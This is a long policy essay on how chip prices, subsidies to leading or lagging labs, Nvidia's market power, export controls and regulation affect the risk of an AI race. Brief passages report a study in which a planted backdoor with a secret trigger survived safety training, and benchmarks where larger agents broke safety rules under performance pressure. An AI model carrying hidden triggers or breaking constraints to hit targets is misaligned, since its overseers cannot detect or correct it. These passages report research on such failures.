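Jensen and colleagues couldn't solve these equations in general, so they computed the outcome for many combinations of values. Their four results held for the combinations they tested but are not mathematically proven.

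### When dearer chips make the race safer

Putting the first equation into the second gives

$$s = \frac{A}{B^{\theta}}\, X_s^{\alpha} X_p^{-\theta\beta}$$

If a lab doubles its computing power and keeps the same split between safety and performance, its odds of a safe outcome are multiplied by $2^{\alpha-\theta\beta}$. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so that safety and performance each grow with the square root of computing power. Doubling then multiplies the odds by 0.84 if θ is 1.5, and by 1.19 if θ is 0.5.

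This is why, when the labs are identical, a higher chip price for all of them makes the race safer if θ is greater than α/β and more dangerous if θ is smaller.

Labs can also change the split when the price changes, which makes the effect smaller. For example, take two identical labs that each start with odds of nine to one, and suppose a disaster costs a lab half as much as the prize is worth. The chance that neither causes a disaster is then:

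| | Chips at half price | Original price | Chips at double price |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 1.5 | 80% | 81% | 82% |
| θ = 0.5 | 83% | 81% | 79% |

With θ at 1.5, halving the price multiplies each lab's odds by 0.94 rather than 0.84, because the labs raise the share of computing power they give to safety from 50% to 54%. They more than double the computing power they use for safety but still end up less safe. Safety spending can therefore rise in amount and as a share while the race becomes more dangerous. This makes a lab's safety budget a poor measure of its safety unless we also know how capable its models have become.

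### Subsidies to one lab

The second result is that a large enough discount for a single lab can make a disaster as unlikely as one wants. The lab's competitors can no longer keep up, so it can stop worrying about speed and use its cheap chips for safety. This result holds only if a disaster would leave the labs worse off and the prize doesn't grow with performance. A lab that valued a more capable AI for its own sake would keep improving performance after its rivals had given up.

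A discount for one lab has to be very large to make a disaster much less likely, and the supplier would have to give its chips away to come close to eliminating the risk. In the example with identical labs and θ at 1.5, a 50% discount for one lab slightly reduces the chance of avoiding a disaster, from 81.0% to 80.6%. A 90% discount raises it to 81.4%, and a 99% discount raises it to 85%.

#### Leaders and laggards

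The third result is that when labs differ in ability and θ is high enough, a discount for the more productive lab is better for safety than the same discount for the laggard. Helping the laggard narrows the gap between the labs, and both cut corners to stay competitive. If θ is low, labs gain little by cutting corners, and helping the laggard can be better. In the version where only the winner can cause a disaster, helping the leader is better whenever θ is above −1, which covers almost every plausible case.

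Jensen's summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, adds that a small lead can be especially dangerous because the trailing lab may be able to catch up by giving up some safety. *Racing to the Precipice* found much the same for a leader whose rival is just behind.

To see what this means for the supplier as well, suppose the leader gets twice as much performance as the laggard from the same chips, θ is 1.5, and a chip that sells for 1 costs 0.25 to make. Revenue and profit are relative to 100 when both labs pay the normal price:

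| | Leader's chance of winning | Chance of no disaster | Supplier's revenue | Supplier's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pay the normal price | 57% | 78.4% | 100 | 100 |
| Leader pays half | 62% | 78.8% | 96 | 81 |
| Laggard pays half | 51% | 77.4% | 100 | 82 |
| Both pay half | 56% | 77.4% | 98 | 65 |
| Leader pays double | 51% | 78.4% | 102 | 111 |

When the laggard gets the discount, the leader's odds of avoiding a disaster fall from 6.9 to 6.5 and the laggard's from 8.7 to 8.4. The laggard becomes less careful even though its chips are cheaper, because it has more computing power and a better chance of winning.

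#### Cautious labs

The fourth result is that subsidizing the most careful lab can backfire. Jensen and colleagues consider two kinds of caution.

A lab may be cautious because it thinks safety is hard to achieve. If its competitor thinks safety is trivially easy, and only the winner can cause a disaster, subsidising the cautious lab is better for safety. If the two labs' beliefs are closer, the same subsidy often makes the race more dangerous.

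A lab may instead be cautious because it expects to lose more from a disaster. In that case it is often better to help the less cautious lab. A reckless lab that falls behind cuts its safety work sharply to catch up, while a cautious lab in the same position doesn't. A subsidy for the reckless lab puts it ahead and gives it less reason to take risks.

I would be wary of acting on this last result. It assumes that the reckless lab uses part of its advantage to improve safety, and a government that rewarded recklessness with cheap chips would also give every lab a reason to appear reckless. The model leaves out this incentive because it treats the labs' attitudes as fixed and known to everyone. As Jensen and colleagues point out, it also leaves out labs that care about safety for its own sake. All the labs in the model value safety only because they would lose money or the prize in a disaster.

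### What the supplier wants and what a safety planner wants

If θ is high, a planner who wants only to prevent a disaster would rather help the leader than the laggard, and might do so with cheap chips. A supplier that wants a strong alternative to its largest customer might also offer cheap chips, but it would rather offer them to a laggard that could take over much of that customer's order.

The example also weakens the case against the supplier. Neither discount pays for itself, because the supplier has to make many more chips for about the same revenue. The supplier profits most by charging the leader double, which leaves safety unchanged because the leader's higher costs slow it down enough to offset the danger of a closer race. As in the earlier contest example, a surcharge evens out the race without speeding it up. The danger comes from help that adds computing power, such as loans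 and guarantees that let a laggard buy chips it couldn't otherwise afford, and this is the kind of help Nvidia gives.

Governments rarely subsidise computing power to make AI safer. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) reports that Beijing's city government gives 100 million yuan a year to firms involved in large AI model services, and that Shenzhen's programme is worth 500 million yuan a year and covers up to half of a firm's computing costs. In the paper's economic model, subsidising an AI model provider lowers its prices and leads its customers to use more of its services. This benefits consumers, but the economic model doesn't include the risk of a disaster.

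In the example, halving or doubling a price changes the chance of avoiding a disaster by at most about two percentage points, and sometimes hardly at all. This fits Jensen's conclusion that changing prices isn't an especially promising way to improve safety. He expects more from discounts with conditions, such as passing a safety audit.

Deciding what the chips are used for could achieve more. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a regulator that can move computing power into safety research, either from a lab's customers or from its capability research. In the main scenario, moving it from customers, mostly early on, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. Customers lose services worth about two months of normal use. Capability research becomes the better source if it takes up more than about 64% of a lab's computing power, or if customers couldn't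 use the chips freed when that research ends. A chip supplier can't make this choice for a lab, because the same chips serve customers and run both kinds of research.

### How a monopoly price restrains the race

A supplier with little competition charges more and sells less than competing suppliers would. At a gross margin of 75%, a chip sells for four times what it costs to make. The two identical labs in the example would spend nearly the same amount on chips at any price, so they would use about four times as many if they could buy them at cost. The chance of avoiding a disaster would then fall from 81% to 79% if θ is 1.5, and rise to 85% if θ is 0.5.

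If θ is high, the high chip price Nvidia wants would also slow the race, as a planner would want. This is an objection to the whole argument that a dominant supplier makes the race more dangerous, because breaking Nvidia's hold on the market could make chips cheaper and the race faster.

The economist James Buchanan made a similar point about pollution in 1969. He argued that the standard remedy, a tax equal to the harm the pollution causes, is right only in competitive industries. A monopolist already produces too little, so if a tax makes it produce even less, the harm from the lost output can exceed the benefit of cleaner air. Wallace Oates and Diana Strassmann replied in 1984 that the gains from such a tax would probably be far larger than the losses.

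Meredith Fowlie, Mar Reguant and Stephen Ryan tested the two views on American cement, which comes from a few large producers. They modelled how firms enter, leave and invest in response to a carbon price. When a ton of carbon did $45 of harm, the best tax was $15 in inland markets and $5 near the coast, according to Microeconomic Insights' *Can market based regulation reduce greenhouse gas emissions?* The coastal tax was lower because buyers there could switch to imported cement, which pollutes just as much. Adding a tax on imports raised the best coastal rate to $25, still below the $45 of harm, so Buchanan's concern was serious in this industry at least.

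By the same reasoning, a government that wanted to tax computing power should treat Nvidia's margin as a tax that labs already pay. But the comparison with pollution has limits. More cement always means more carbon, while more computing power makes AI more dangerous only if θ is high enough. Google's TPUs are like imported cement, since a high Nvidia price does little to slow a lab that has its own chips. And unlike a tax collector, Nvidia returns some of its profit to the labs as investments and guarantees.

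Nvidia's $390 billion of supply commitments suggest that it expects to earn more by selling many more chips than by holding back output as a monopolist might. A high margin today is therefore only a weak reason to expect a slow race in a few years.

### What is known about θ

Nobody has measured θ for the risk of a catastrophe. Some recent work measures something close to it for less serious failures. In the model, a lab that wants to keep its odds of avoiding a disaster constant must increase its safety computing in line with

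$$X_s \propto X_p^{\theta\beta/\alpha}$$

If this exponent is below 1, safety needs a shrinking share of computing power as models grow, and θ is below α/β. Cheaper chips would then make the race safer.

Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, estimated how the computing power needed to correct particular problems grows with the size of a model:

| Problem | Models tested | Exponent |
|---|---|---|
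| Spam classifiers that attackers can fool | Pythia, up to 2.8 billion parameters | 0.60 |
| Stated willingness to seek power, resist correction and so on | Qwen2.5, up to 72 billion | 0.48 |
| Choosing false answers | Qwen2.5, up to 72 billion | −0.05 |
| Agreeing with the user's opinions | Qwen2.5, up to 72 billion | 0.89, but too uncertain to classify |

The computing power needed for the classifiers fell from about 0.3% to 0.03% of that used in the original training as the models grew. Taken at face value, these results put θ below α/β and suggest that cheap chips are good for safety.

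There are good reasons to doubt these exponents. Smaller classifiers went through more rounds of training than larger ones, which probably makes the first exponent too low. For the Qwen models, the exponents rose towards 1 at the largest sizes. Canale also proves that if total safety work is a sum of problems that grow at different rates, measurements on small models will underestimate its growth, because the fastest-growing problem eventually makes up most of the total.

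The most worrying result doesn't include an exponent. Canale planted a hidden behaviour with a secret trigger. Safety training removed it quickly when the trainer knew the trigger, but otherwise the behaviour survived in four of the five model sizes. If the most dangerous failures are ones that developers don't know to look for, extra computing power for safety may do little to fix them. In the model's terms, α would then be close to zero, and almost any positive θ would make cheaper chips dangerous.

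Evidence on whether larger models are safer is mixed. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compared small and large models from the same families under pressure to meet a performance target. Some larger models broke safety rules that the smaller ones had kept, and others did the reverse. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) found that models' failures become more inconsistent the longer they reason and act, but the effect of model size varied between experiments.

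Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes a case that fits a positive θ. Claude Mythos Preview seemed to be the best-behaved model the company had released, but Anthropic still judged its overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models" because it was much more capable and people were using it with less supervision. Behaviour also doesn't always improve with each new model. Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, did slightly worse in Anthropic's tests of behaviour.

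θ is therefore probably positive for the risks that matter most, but it is impossible to say whether it exceeds α/β. The answer may also depend on time, which Jensen and colleagues leave out. In Gan's model of racing labs, half of the normal progress in safety research needs no dedicated computing power, and quadrupling the share of computing power for safety only makes progress 1.5 times as fast. Cheaper chips would bring dangerous capabilities sooner without giving researchers more months to understand them. If safety work is mostly limited by time, expensive chips are better for safety even if Canale's exponents are right.

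### Entry, exit and a fixed supply of chips

Jensen and colleagues keep the number of labs fixed, and this assumption can determine whether cheaper chips make a disaster more or less likely. Suppose cheaper chips allow a third identical lab to join the two in the example. With θ at 0.5, halving the price raises the chance of avoiding a disaster from 81% to 83% if no new lab enters, but lowers it to 74% if one does. When the third lab enters, each lab is still a little safer than before the price cut, but three labs could cause a disaster instead of two.

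Entry can therefore reverse the first result, and its effect is several times larger than the direct effect of the price. The same applies to exit, so a higher price that drove a struggling lab out of the race would improve safety even if θ were low. The effect of entry or exit would probably be much smaller if only the winner could cause a disaster, since an extra lab would then affect safety only by changing how the others behave.

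The result about leaders and laggards holds up better when labs can leave the race. A large discount for the leader might drive the laggard out, which would reduce the risk further, while a discount for the laggard might keep it in, which would raise the risk. Both effects strengthen the reason to help the leader if θ is high.

The first result also changes when the supply of chips is fixed. The labs can't all buy more when the price falls, so a lower price mostly moves money from Nvidia to whoever gets the chips. The lower price affects safety only if the labs take chips from buyers outside the race, or spend their savings on something else that speeds them up.

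When two unequal labs share a fixed number of chips, a discount for one still affects safety because its extra chips must come from the other. Charging the leader half its rival's price raises the chance of avoiding a disaster from 78.4% to about 79%, while the same discount for the laggard lowers it to about 78%. Helping the laggard does less harm than when chips are plentiful, because it no longer adds computing power to the race. Using scarce chips to bring in a new lab would still shift resources from safety to speed, as Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found.

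## Governing AI through the chip supplier

Jensen argues that safety conditions on chip sales are more promising than price changes. Someone would have to enforce them, and the obvious candidate is the company that sells the chips.

### Why regulators look at chips

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) made the standard case for this in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Building a model also takes data, algorithms and skilled people, but data and algorithms are easy to copy, and people can change employers. Chips are easier to control for four reasons:

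- Officials can detect them, because a data centre with tens of thousands of accelerators is large and uses a lot of electricity.
- A seller can keep them from a particular buyer, since a chip can only be in one place at a time.
- Officials can count them and compare their performance.
- Only a few firms make them.

A government could use chips to find out who can build a frontier model, to steer computing power towards some projects, or to cut off a developer that breaks the rules. But Sastry and colleagues also point out that better algorithms let developers do the same work with fewer chips, and that officials could abuse their control over computing power.

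The case for governing AI through the chip supplier mostly leaves out the supplier's own incentives. Nvidia profits from every sale and knows more about its orders than any official does. It can lobby against a rule before the rule takes effect, then decide how hard to look for violations afterwards. American export controls are the best test so far of how much the supplier's incentives matter.

### The American rules on sales to China

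The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a chip about 18 months behind its best, after what SpaceDaily described as intense lobbying by Huang. The newer Blackwell and Rubin chips remained off limits. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) explains that the chips had to pass through the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff. The tariff gave the government a financial interest in the sales too, since $10 billion of sales would bring in about $2.5 billion.

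The conditions are in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The Bureau, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, had previously presumed that it would refuse such sales. From January it considered each one separately, provided the exporter certified that:

- the sale would not delay any American customer's order;
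- the chips would not use factory capacity needed for similar or better chips for American users;
- China would get no more than half as many of these chips as American customers had received;
- the buyer would screen the people using the chips;
- an independent American laboratory would test each shipment.

Officials need Nvidia's figures to check most of the first three conditions. The first condition is also hard to apply during a shortage, because the memory and packaging used in an H200 could often have gone into a newer chip for an American buyer. The rule allows for "normal lead times", so what counts as a delay can be disputed.

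The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau, had pushed staff to speed up H200 approvals. But China refused most of the deliveries, according to Technopolis News.

In November 2026 the government turned to another problem, that Chinese companies could rent restricted chips abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to overseas data centres that provide a lot of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose social media posts.

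The rule also requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the Bureau thinks buyers there are more likely to pass chips on. American-owned companies in those countries are exempt if the exporter reports the sales. It formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era system of export limits that the government never enforced.

EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that a data centre can provide these companies with up to 12 million units of "total processing performance" unless the Bureau approves more. This measure is a chip's speed multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the limit equals about 760 H100s, a tiny fraction of what a frontier lab uses.

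Two days before the rule took effect on 19 November, Kress announced that Nvidia would stop selling H200s in China. The investment bank Jefferies expects the new rules to cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44–62 billion next year, according to Technopolis News. That is about 10–14% of what Nvidia would earn in a year at its October pace. Kress said overall revenue would not suffer, because customers were waiting for newer chips.

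If she is right, losing China would cost Nvidia little while chips are scarce. Nvidia's long campaign to keep selling there would then make more sense as preparation for later years, when it may have more chips than American customers want.

### Checking where chips end up

The November rule requires exporters, foundries and data centres to find out who their customers are and who owns those customers, so Nvidia has to look for reasons to turn down sales.

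Refusing a suspicious buyer costs Nvidia more when fewer other customers are waiting for chips. Suppose the buyer wants $100 million of chips. If another customer would take them at the same price, refusing the sale costs nothing. If the chips would otherwise go unsold, refusing costs about $75 million in gross profit at Nvidia's usual margin. If an illegal sale had a one-in-five chance of being detected, the fine would have to exceed $375 million to make the sale unprofitable on average. A fine that seems large enough during a shortage could therefore be far too small once the shortage ends.

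A seller may also not know where its chips go. Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, made $12 billion of deals for Nvidia chips, some of which may have gone to China, according to reports cited in CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). According to EconoTimes, the Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the next month, and the Justice Department later took over the criminal investigation.

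The Justice Department's public statement didn't accuse Nvidia of wrongdoing. Democrats in the House of Representatives have asked for records of any contact between Nvidia and the investigators, and want to know whether officials halted the inquiry.

Two bills in Congress would leave less to the seller's judgement. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have some way of confirming their location. One method is to have a trusted server send the chip a coded message and time the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a server in Singapore gets a reply within five milliseconds, the chip is no more than 500 kilometres away and can't be in China.

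Location checks could detect smuggling, but they can't identify who is using a chip over the internet, which is the problem the November rule addresses. Nvidia has developed optional tracking software for its customers but opposes compulsory features that could act as a backdoor or kill switch. It has a commercial reason to worry about backdoors, since Chinese regulators summoned it in July 2025 over suspected ones in a chip it had designed for China.

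The GAIN AI Act would have required chip companies to offer their chips to American buyers before exporting them to China and certain other countries. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defence bill in October 2025, but the final bill left it out. Huang had called the act even worse for the United States than the AI Diffusion Rule. Microsoft, a large chip buyer, supported the act, which would have put it ahead of Chinese customers.

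Congress had passed neither bill when the January rule took effect, but the rule gave American buyers a form of priority by requiring exporters to certify that sales to China wouldn't delay American orders. The bill would have made this a legal duty, whereas the Bureau can change its own rule without a vote in Congress.

### Huang's case for selling to China

Huang told Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that giving up the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country". He has argued for years that a large share of the world's AI researchers are Chinese and that the United States benefits if they build on American technology. If they can't buy Nvidia's chips, he says, they will write software for Huawei's, and other countries may later adopt the Chinese system. In May 2025 he called the export controls a failure because Nvidia had lost about half of its share of the Chinese market while local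 chip companies grew stronger.

China's response to the H200 weakens this argument. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Technopolis News that Beijing would rather create demand for its own chip industry than keep relying on better Nvidia hardware. If Beijing wants independence whatever the United States does, selling chips won't keep China dependent and would only give Chinese labs more computing power until Chinese chipmakers catch up.

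Chinese labs still seem to want Nvidia's chips. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of having been trained on Grace Blackwell systems, which the United States bans from export to China. Dan Fisher-Owens, a lawyer who specialises in export rules, said the training may have taken place in data centres outside China. If so, the controls slowed Chinese labs less than supporters of the controls hoped, but Huawei's chips hadn't replaced Nvidia's for training either.

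Huang's concern is more convincing for running models than for training them. Companies that use DeepSeek's V4 model, for example, will be able to choose between Nvidia's chips and Huawei's. The export controls may have sped this up, although the Chinese government had already made self-sufficiency in chips a goal.

Nvidia also has a commercial reason to want Chinese customers, because another large group of buyers would make it less dependent on American labs and hyperscalers. The sales would help labs that are behind in the race, since estimates cited in a Senate letter, as described by EconoTimes, put Chinese labs six to nine months behind American ones. Huang could still be right about the national interest, but he would have good reason to make the same argument if he were wrong.

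*Racing to the Precipice* describes a model in which a leader with a larger lead can be more careful without losing the race, so export controls that hold back Chinese labs might help safety. But the controls also encourage China to make chips that American officials can't track or withhold. A government will probably have to trade off a larger lead now against control over Chinese computing power later.

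### Lobbying and the fear of speaking out

Huang's lobbying succeeded in December 2025 but failed within a year. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule and directed the Bureau to issue it. The press release does not explain this unusual arrangement. The rule came out days after Huang resigned, so it is hard to tell how much his departure mattered.

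Nvidia may also influence policy by making people reluctant to criticise it. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, collected accounts from a range of people and wrote that fear was widespread among think-tank researchers and other policy experts whose work went against Nvidia's interests. They had heard rumours that the company had tried to get critics fired and encouraged hostile news stories. People also told him that major AI companies privately disagreed with Nvidia's policy positions but kept quiet because speaking out could damage their business.

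Adler found no proof that Nvidia had done anything wrong, and he left open whether the fear of punishment was justified. Much of his evidence is second-hand, and readers can't check the anonymous accounts. But such fear could distort the debate even if Nvidia has never punished anyone. A lab whose chips arrive late can't easily tell whether Nvidia is punishing it or has run short of chips.

Labs that depend less on Nvidia should find it easier to speak out. Anthropic, which can also use TPUs and Trainium, has publicly supported strict export controls. This is consistent with that expectation, but Anthropic also has strong views on safety and might have done the same without access to other chips. Officials who rely on researchers and labs for advice should still treat silence about Nvidia as weak evidence of agreement.

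### An accord that leaves speed free

Nvidia has also made a promise about safety. On 29 September 2026, Huang joined Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI to sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As described by Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of protection:

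1. Internal controls monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the results.

These duties cover Nvidia's development of its own Nemotron models but not its chip sales. Nvidia could comply fully with the accord while supplying a lab that had failed its audit, and it doesn't have to tell anyone how many chips each lab receives.

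The accord is voluntary and sets no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). His adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility for safety, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start".

Gan objects that the accord leaves every lab free to develop as fast as it likes. Even if the audits made safety research more productive, the labs in Gan's model would use part of the benefit to speed up. With safety research 25% more productive, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63% if labs kept their pace. Instead, they raise the share of computing power they use for capability research from 50% to 61%, so it falls only to 66%.

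The accord suggests that its four layers might eventually become law. Gan points out that this would make them compulsory but still let each lab choose its own speed. Audits would still help, since they lower the chance of catastrophe by 9 percentage points in this example. Gan's model doesn't cover how well auditors work or what happens when they find a problem. A law that stopped a lab from training a stronger model after a failed audit would indirectly limit its speed.

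Chip sales records don't show how a lab uses its chips. To enforce a limit on how fast labs develop AI, officials would also need reports from inside the labs and their cloud companies.

### Competition law and the race

The US Justice Department is looking into two of Nvidia's deals, including one with Groq, which designs chips for inference. In December 2025 Nvidia took a non-exclusive licence to Groq's technology and hired several of its executives, including its founder, Jonathan Ross. Companies have to report large mergers to the government, which can block them. Officials are examining whether Nvidia chose a licence and hiring instead of a merger to avoid a merger review, according to a *New York Times* report cited in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* (Stanciuc, 2026).

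Groq still exists and can license its technology to others, so officials would have to show that its deal with Nvidia worked like a merger even though Nvidia didn't buy the company. They could seek fines but probably wouldn't undo the deal. Nvidia's spokesperson called the deal a prime example of the American system promoting innovation and benefiting consumers.

Nvidia's other deal is its purchase of Hugging Face for almost $13 billion. Tom's Hardware's *Dept of Justice reportedly probes Nvidia* cites a Reuters report that officials have asked how the purchase could affect Nvidia's competitors. Nvidia could make its own chips the easiest choice for people who download models from the site. This would matter most to small developers. The largest labs distribute their own models, so they would notice little difference.

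In the bargaining example, the supplier lost more when the leader got its own chips than it gained when the laggard caught up. So Nvidia might gain more from using deals like these to weaken other sources of chips than from helping a laggard. Neither inquiry has shown that this was the purpose of the deals.

Competition authorities usually want more rivals, but in most of the race models, adding labs increases the danger. The Groq inquiry conflicts with this only indirectly, because it concerns competition among chip companies rather than labs. More chip companies would mean cheaper chips, which in Jensen and colleagues' model make a disaster more likely only if safety becomes hard enough as AI models improve. The larger risk is that cheaper chips could also help new labs enter.

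When several companies sell AI chips, regulators have more sellers to watch, but they can compare the companies' records, and no single company can threaten to withhold its cooperation. A government that protected Nvidia's position so that it could regulate AI through one company would also protect Nvidia's influence over the rules.

#### Whether AI is a natural monopoly

The conflict with competition policy would matter less if only one lab could survive anyway. Economists call a market a natural monopoly if one firm can serve all of it more cheaply than several could. Vipra and Korinek argued in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, because developing a model costs a great deal and serving one more user costs little.

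The opposing view is that AI is not a natural monopoly, because labs also spend heavily on chips to serve users. Suppose one lab serving every user would spend 20 on development and 80 on serving them. Two labs that each served half the users would duplicate only the development cost, so they would spend 120 together, and competition might easily be worth the extra 20. If development were 60 of the original 100, two labs would spend 160, and a single lab would look much more attractive.

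Development costs keep rising, which supports Vipra and Korinek's view. But a model stays ahead only for a short time, users can switch easily, and five labs are still at the frontier. This suggests that several labs would remain in the race even without Nvidia's support. If so, limiting that support would be less likely to create a monopoly, but it would also do less to slow the race.

### Comparing the remedies

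A government has six main options:

| Remedy | Supplier's profit | Gap between labs | Effect on safety | How a lab or supplier could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published allocation rules | Little change if Nvidia already follows its queue | Little change, since rich labs still order first | Depends on what rivals learn | Favours in financing or engineering |
| Equal terms for all buyers | Could rise | Wider between labs that depend on Nvidia | Small and uncertain | Special deals with other chip suppliers |
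| Limits on stakes in labs | Small loss | Wider between Google and independent labs | Better if fewer labs race | Guarantees, or money from other suppliers |
| Safety conditions on sales | Small loss in a shortage, larger later | Wider if small labs fail | Could be large | TPUs, Trainium or rented chips |
| Tax on computing power | Falls | Little change | Better only if safety gets much harder as models improve | Data centres abroad, or chips the tax misses |
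| Direct rules for labs | Uncertain | Little change if all slow down together | Largest in Gan's model | Secret research or foreign labs |

#### Rules on how Nvidia sells

If Nvidia published order and delivery dates, outsiders could check Huang's claim that it serves customers in the order they buy. The dates would also help a lab find out whether a late delivery was a punishment. But rivals might learn each other's plans from them. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, this usually makes a race more dangerous, though in Fudenberg and Koh's it can help firms slow down together. Nvidia could avoid most of this risk by giving the full records privately to a regulator and publishing only average waiting times for each type of customer.

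Requiring Nvidia to offer all labs equal terms could increase its profit. In Hart and Tirole's model, a law that made the supplier offer both labs the same public terms would let it credibly commit to selling fewer chips. In the earlier example, the supplier would earn 12.5% more. The labs would buy 25% fewer chips, which would slow them down, and they would charge their users 50% more.

A rule requiring the chip supplier to offer every lab equal terms could widen or narrow the gap between labs, depending on who would otherwise get the discounts. When customers have no other supplier, the supplier tends to charge the weaker one less, so equal terms would help the leader. When the stronger lab can use its own chips, it may get the discount instead, and equal terms would help the laggard. If Dylan Patel is right that cloud companies already pay the same price, the rule would have to cover delivery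 dates, payment terms and engineering help to make much difference.

Limiting Nvidia's stakes in frontier labs would remove one reason for it to favour particular labs. This wouldn't cost Nvidia much, because the nearly $50 billion it has invested in them equals about two months of its operating income. A limit on shares alone would miss the Ohio guarantee, which involves no OpenAI shares, so the law would also have to cover loans, guarantees and promises to rent unused capacity.

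A rule that stopped Nvidia from funding new labs would also have to cover other chip suppliers. Otherwise, Google or Amazon might fund a lab in return for its using their chips, and Google would then be funding a competitor of its own lab. If nobody replaced Nvidia's money, independent labs would suffer more than Google or Meta. Fewer labs would make the race safer in most of the models, but the remaining ones would include some of the world's largest companies, which competition authorities are already trying to restrain.

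#### Conditions and taxes

A safety condition would let chip companies sell to a frontier lab only if the lab had passed an independent audit. The accord already expects labs to hire outside auditors, so a government could require a passing result before each large delivery. As with exports, refusing a sale would cost Nvidia very little today but much more once supply catches up with demand, and officials would then have to monitor the company much more closely.

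A lab that Nvidia turned away could order TPUs or AMD chips, or rent Nvidia chips from a cloud company that had bought them earlier. The condition on sales would therefore have to apply to every large seller and cloud company. The November export rule is one example of how to do this, since it makes data centres responsible for who uses their chips. Google would still be difficult to cover because it supplies DeepMind without an ordinary sale, so officials would have to apply the condition to the use of the chips instead.

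Safety conditions could widen the gap between labs, because a small lab may struggle to pay for the audits. In the race models, safety would improve if the weakest labs dropped out for this reason. A government that wanted to avoid this effect could pay for the audits itself, which would be much cheaper than subsidising chips.

A tax on computing power would work more broadly. In the contest between two equal labs, the labs together buy 50 chips at a price of 1 each. A tax of 1 per chip doubles the price the labs pay, so they buy 25. They still spend 50, but half of it goes to the government. Nvidia's profit falls from 37.5 to 18.75 if it doesn't change its own price. The race slows by half, and neither lab gains on the other.

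The effect on safety is smaller and could go either way, as with any rise in chip prices. A tax that pushed a lab out of the race would probably matter more than one that only slowed every lab down.

A tax on chip sales would miss most of Google's TPUs, because Google doesn't buy them from a chip company at a market price. A tax on processing performance would cover them, and export officials already have a unit for measuring it. Companies could still avoid the tax by building data centres abroad, unless other countries charged a similar one.

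#### Rules for the labs themselves

Direct rules on how labs develop models have an advantage over all of these remedies because a lab can't escape such rules by changing chips. In Gan's model, a limit on capability research that applies to all labs reduces the chance of catastrophe far more than the audits alone could. The limit works because it stops a careful lab from losing its place to a faster one, though how much more it helps than the audits depends on Gan's assumptions.

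Nvidia might not lose much from such a limit. In Gan's model, computing power keeps growing, and labs use whatever they can't use for research to serve customers. But the model leaves out prices and demand, so it can't show whether customers would pay for all those chips. If demand for AI services grows mainly because models improve, slower progress would eventually reduce Nvidia's sales. The company would then have a reason to lobby against the limit, even though it doesn't mention Nvidia.

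Labs that agreed on a limit among themselves could face legal trouble, since competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Gan notes that under Justice Department guidance, officials weigh the benefits of qualifying research ventures and technical standards work against their harm to competition. A pact on safe research would be easier to defend than one on prices or sales, but a government rule would largely avoid the legal risk.

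The main weakness of a common limit is that a lab could get ahead by secretly breaking it. Chip records could help inspectors detect this. If a lab reported 500,000 accelerators and its suppliers had delivered 700,000, inspectors would know to ask about the other 200,000. They would need figures from Google, Amazon, AMD and the cloud companies as well as Nvidia. A supplier would also have less to lose from reporting its deliveries than from refusing customers.

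Officials could check the suppliers' figures against the records of TSMC, which packages most advanced accelerators, including those that compete with Nvidia's. Switching from GPUs to custom accelerators therefore wouldn't hide a lab's chips. The November rule already requires chip factories and packaging companies to investigate some of their customers. TSMC also wants to protect its sales, but it earns money whichever designer wins an order, so it has less to gain than Nvidia from hiding how many chips a particular lab receives. This system wouldn't cover chips that Chinese companies design and make in China.
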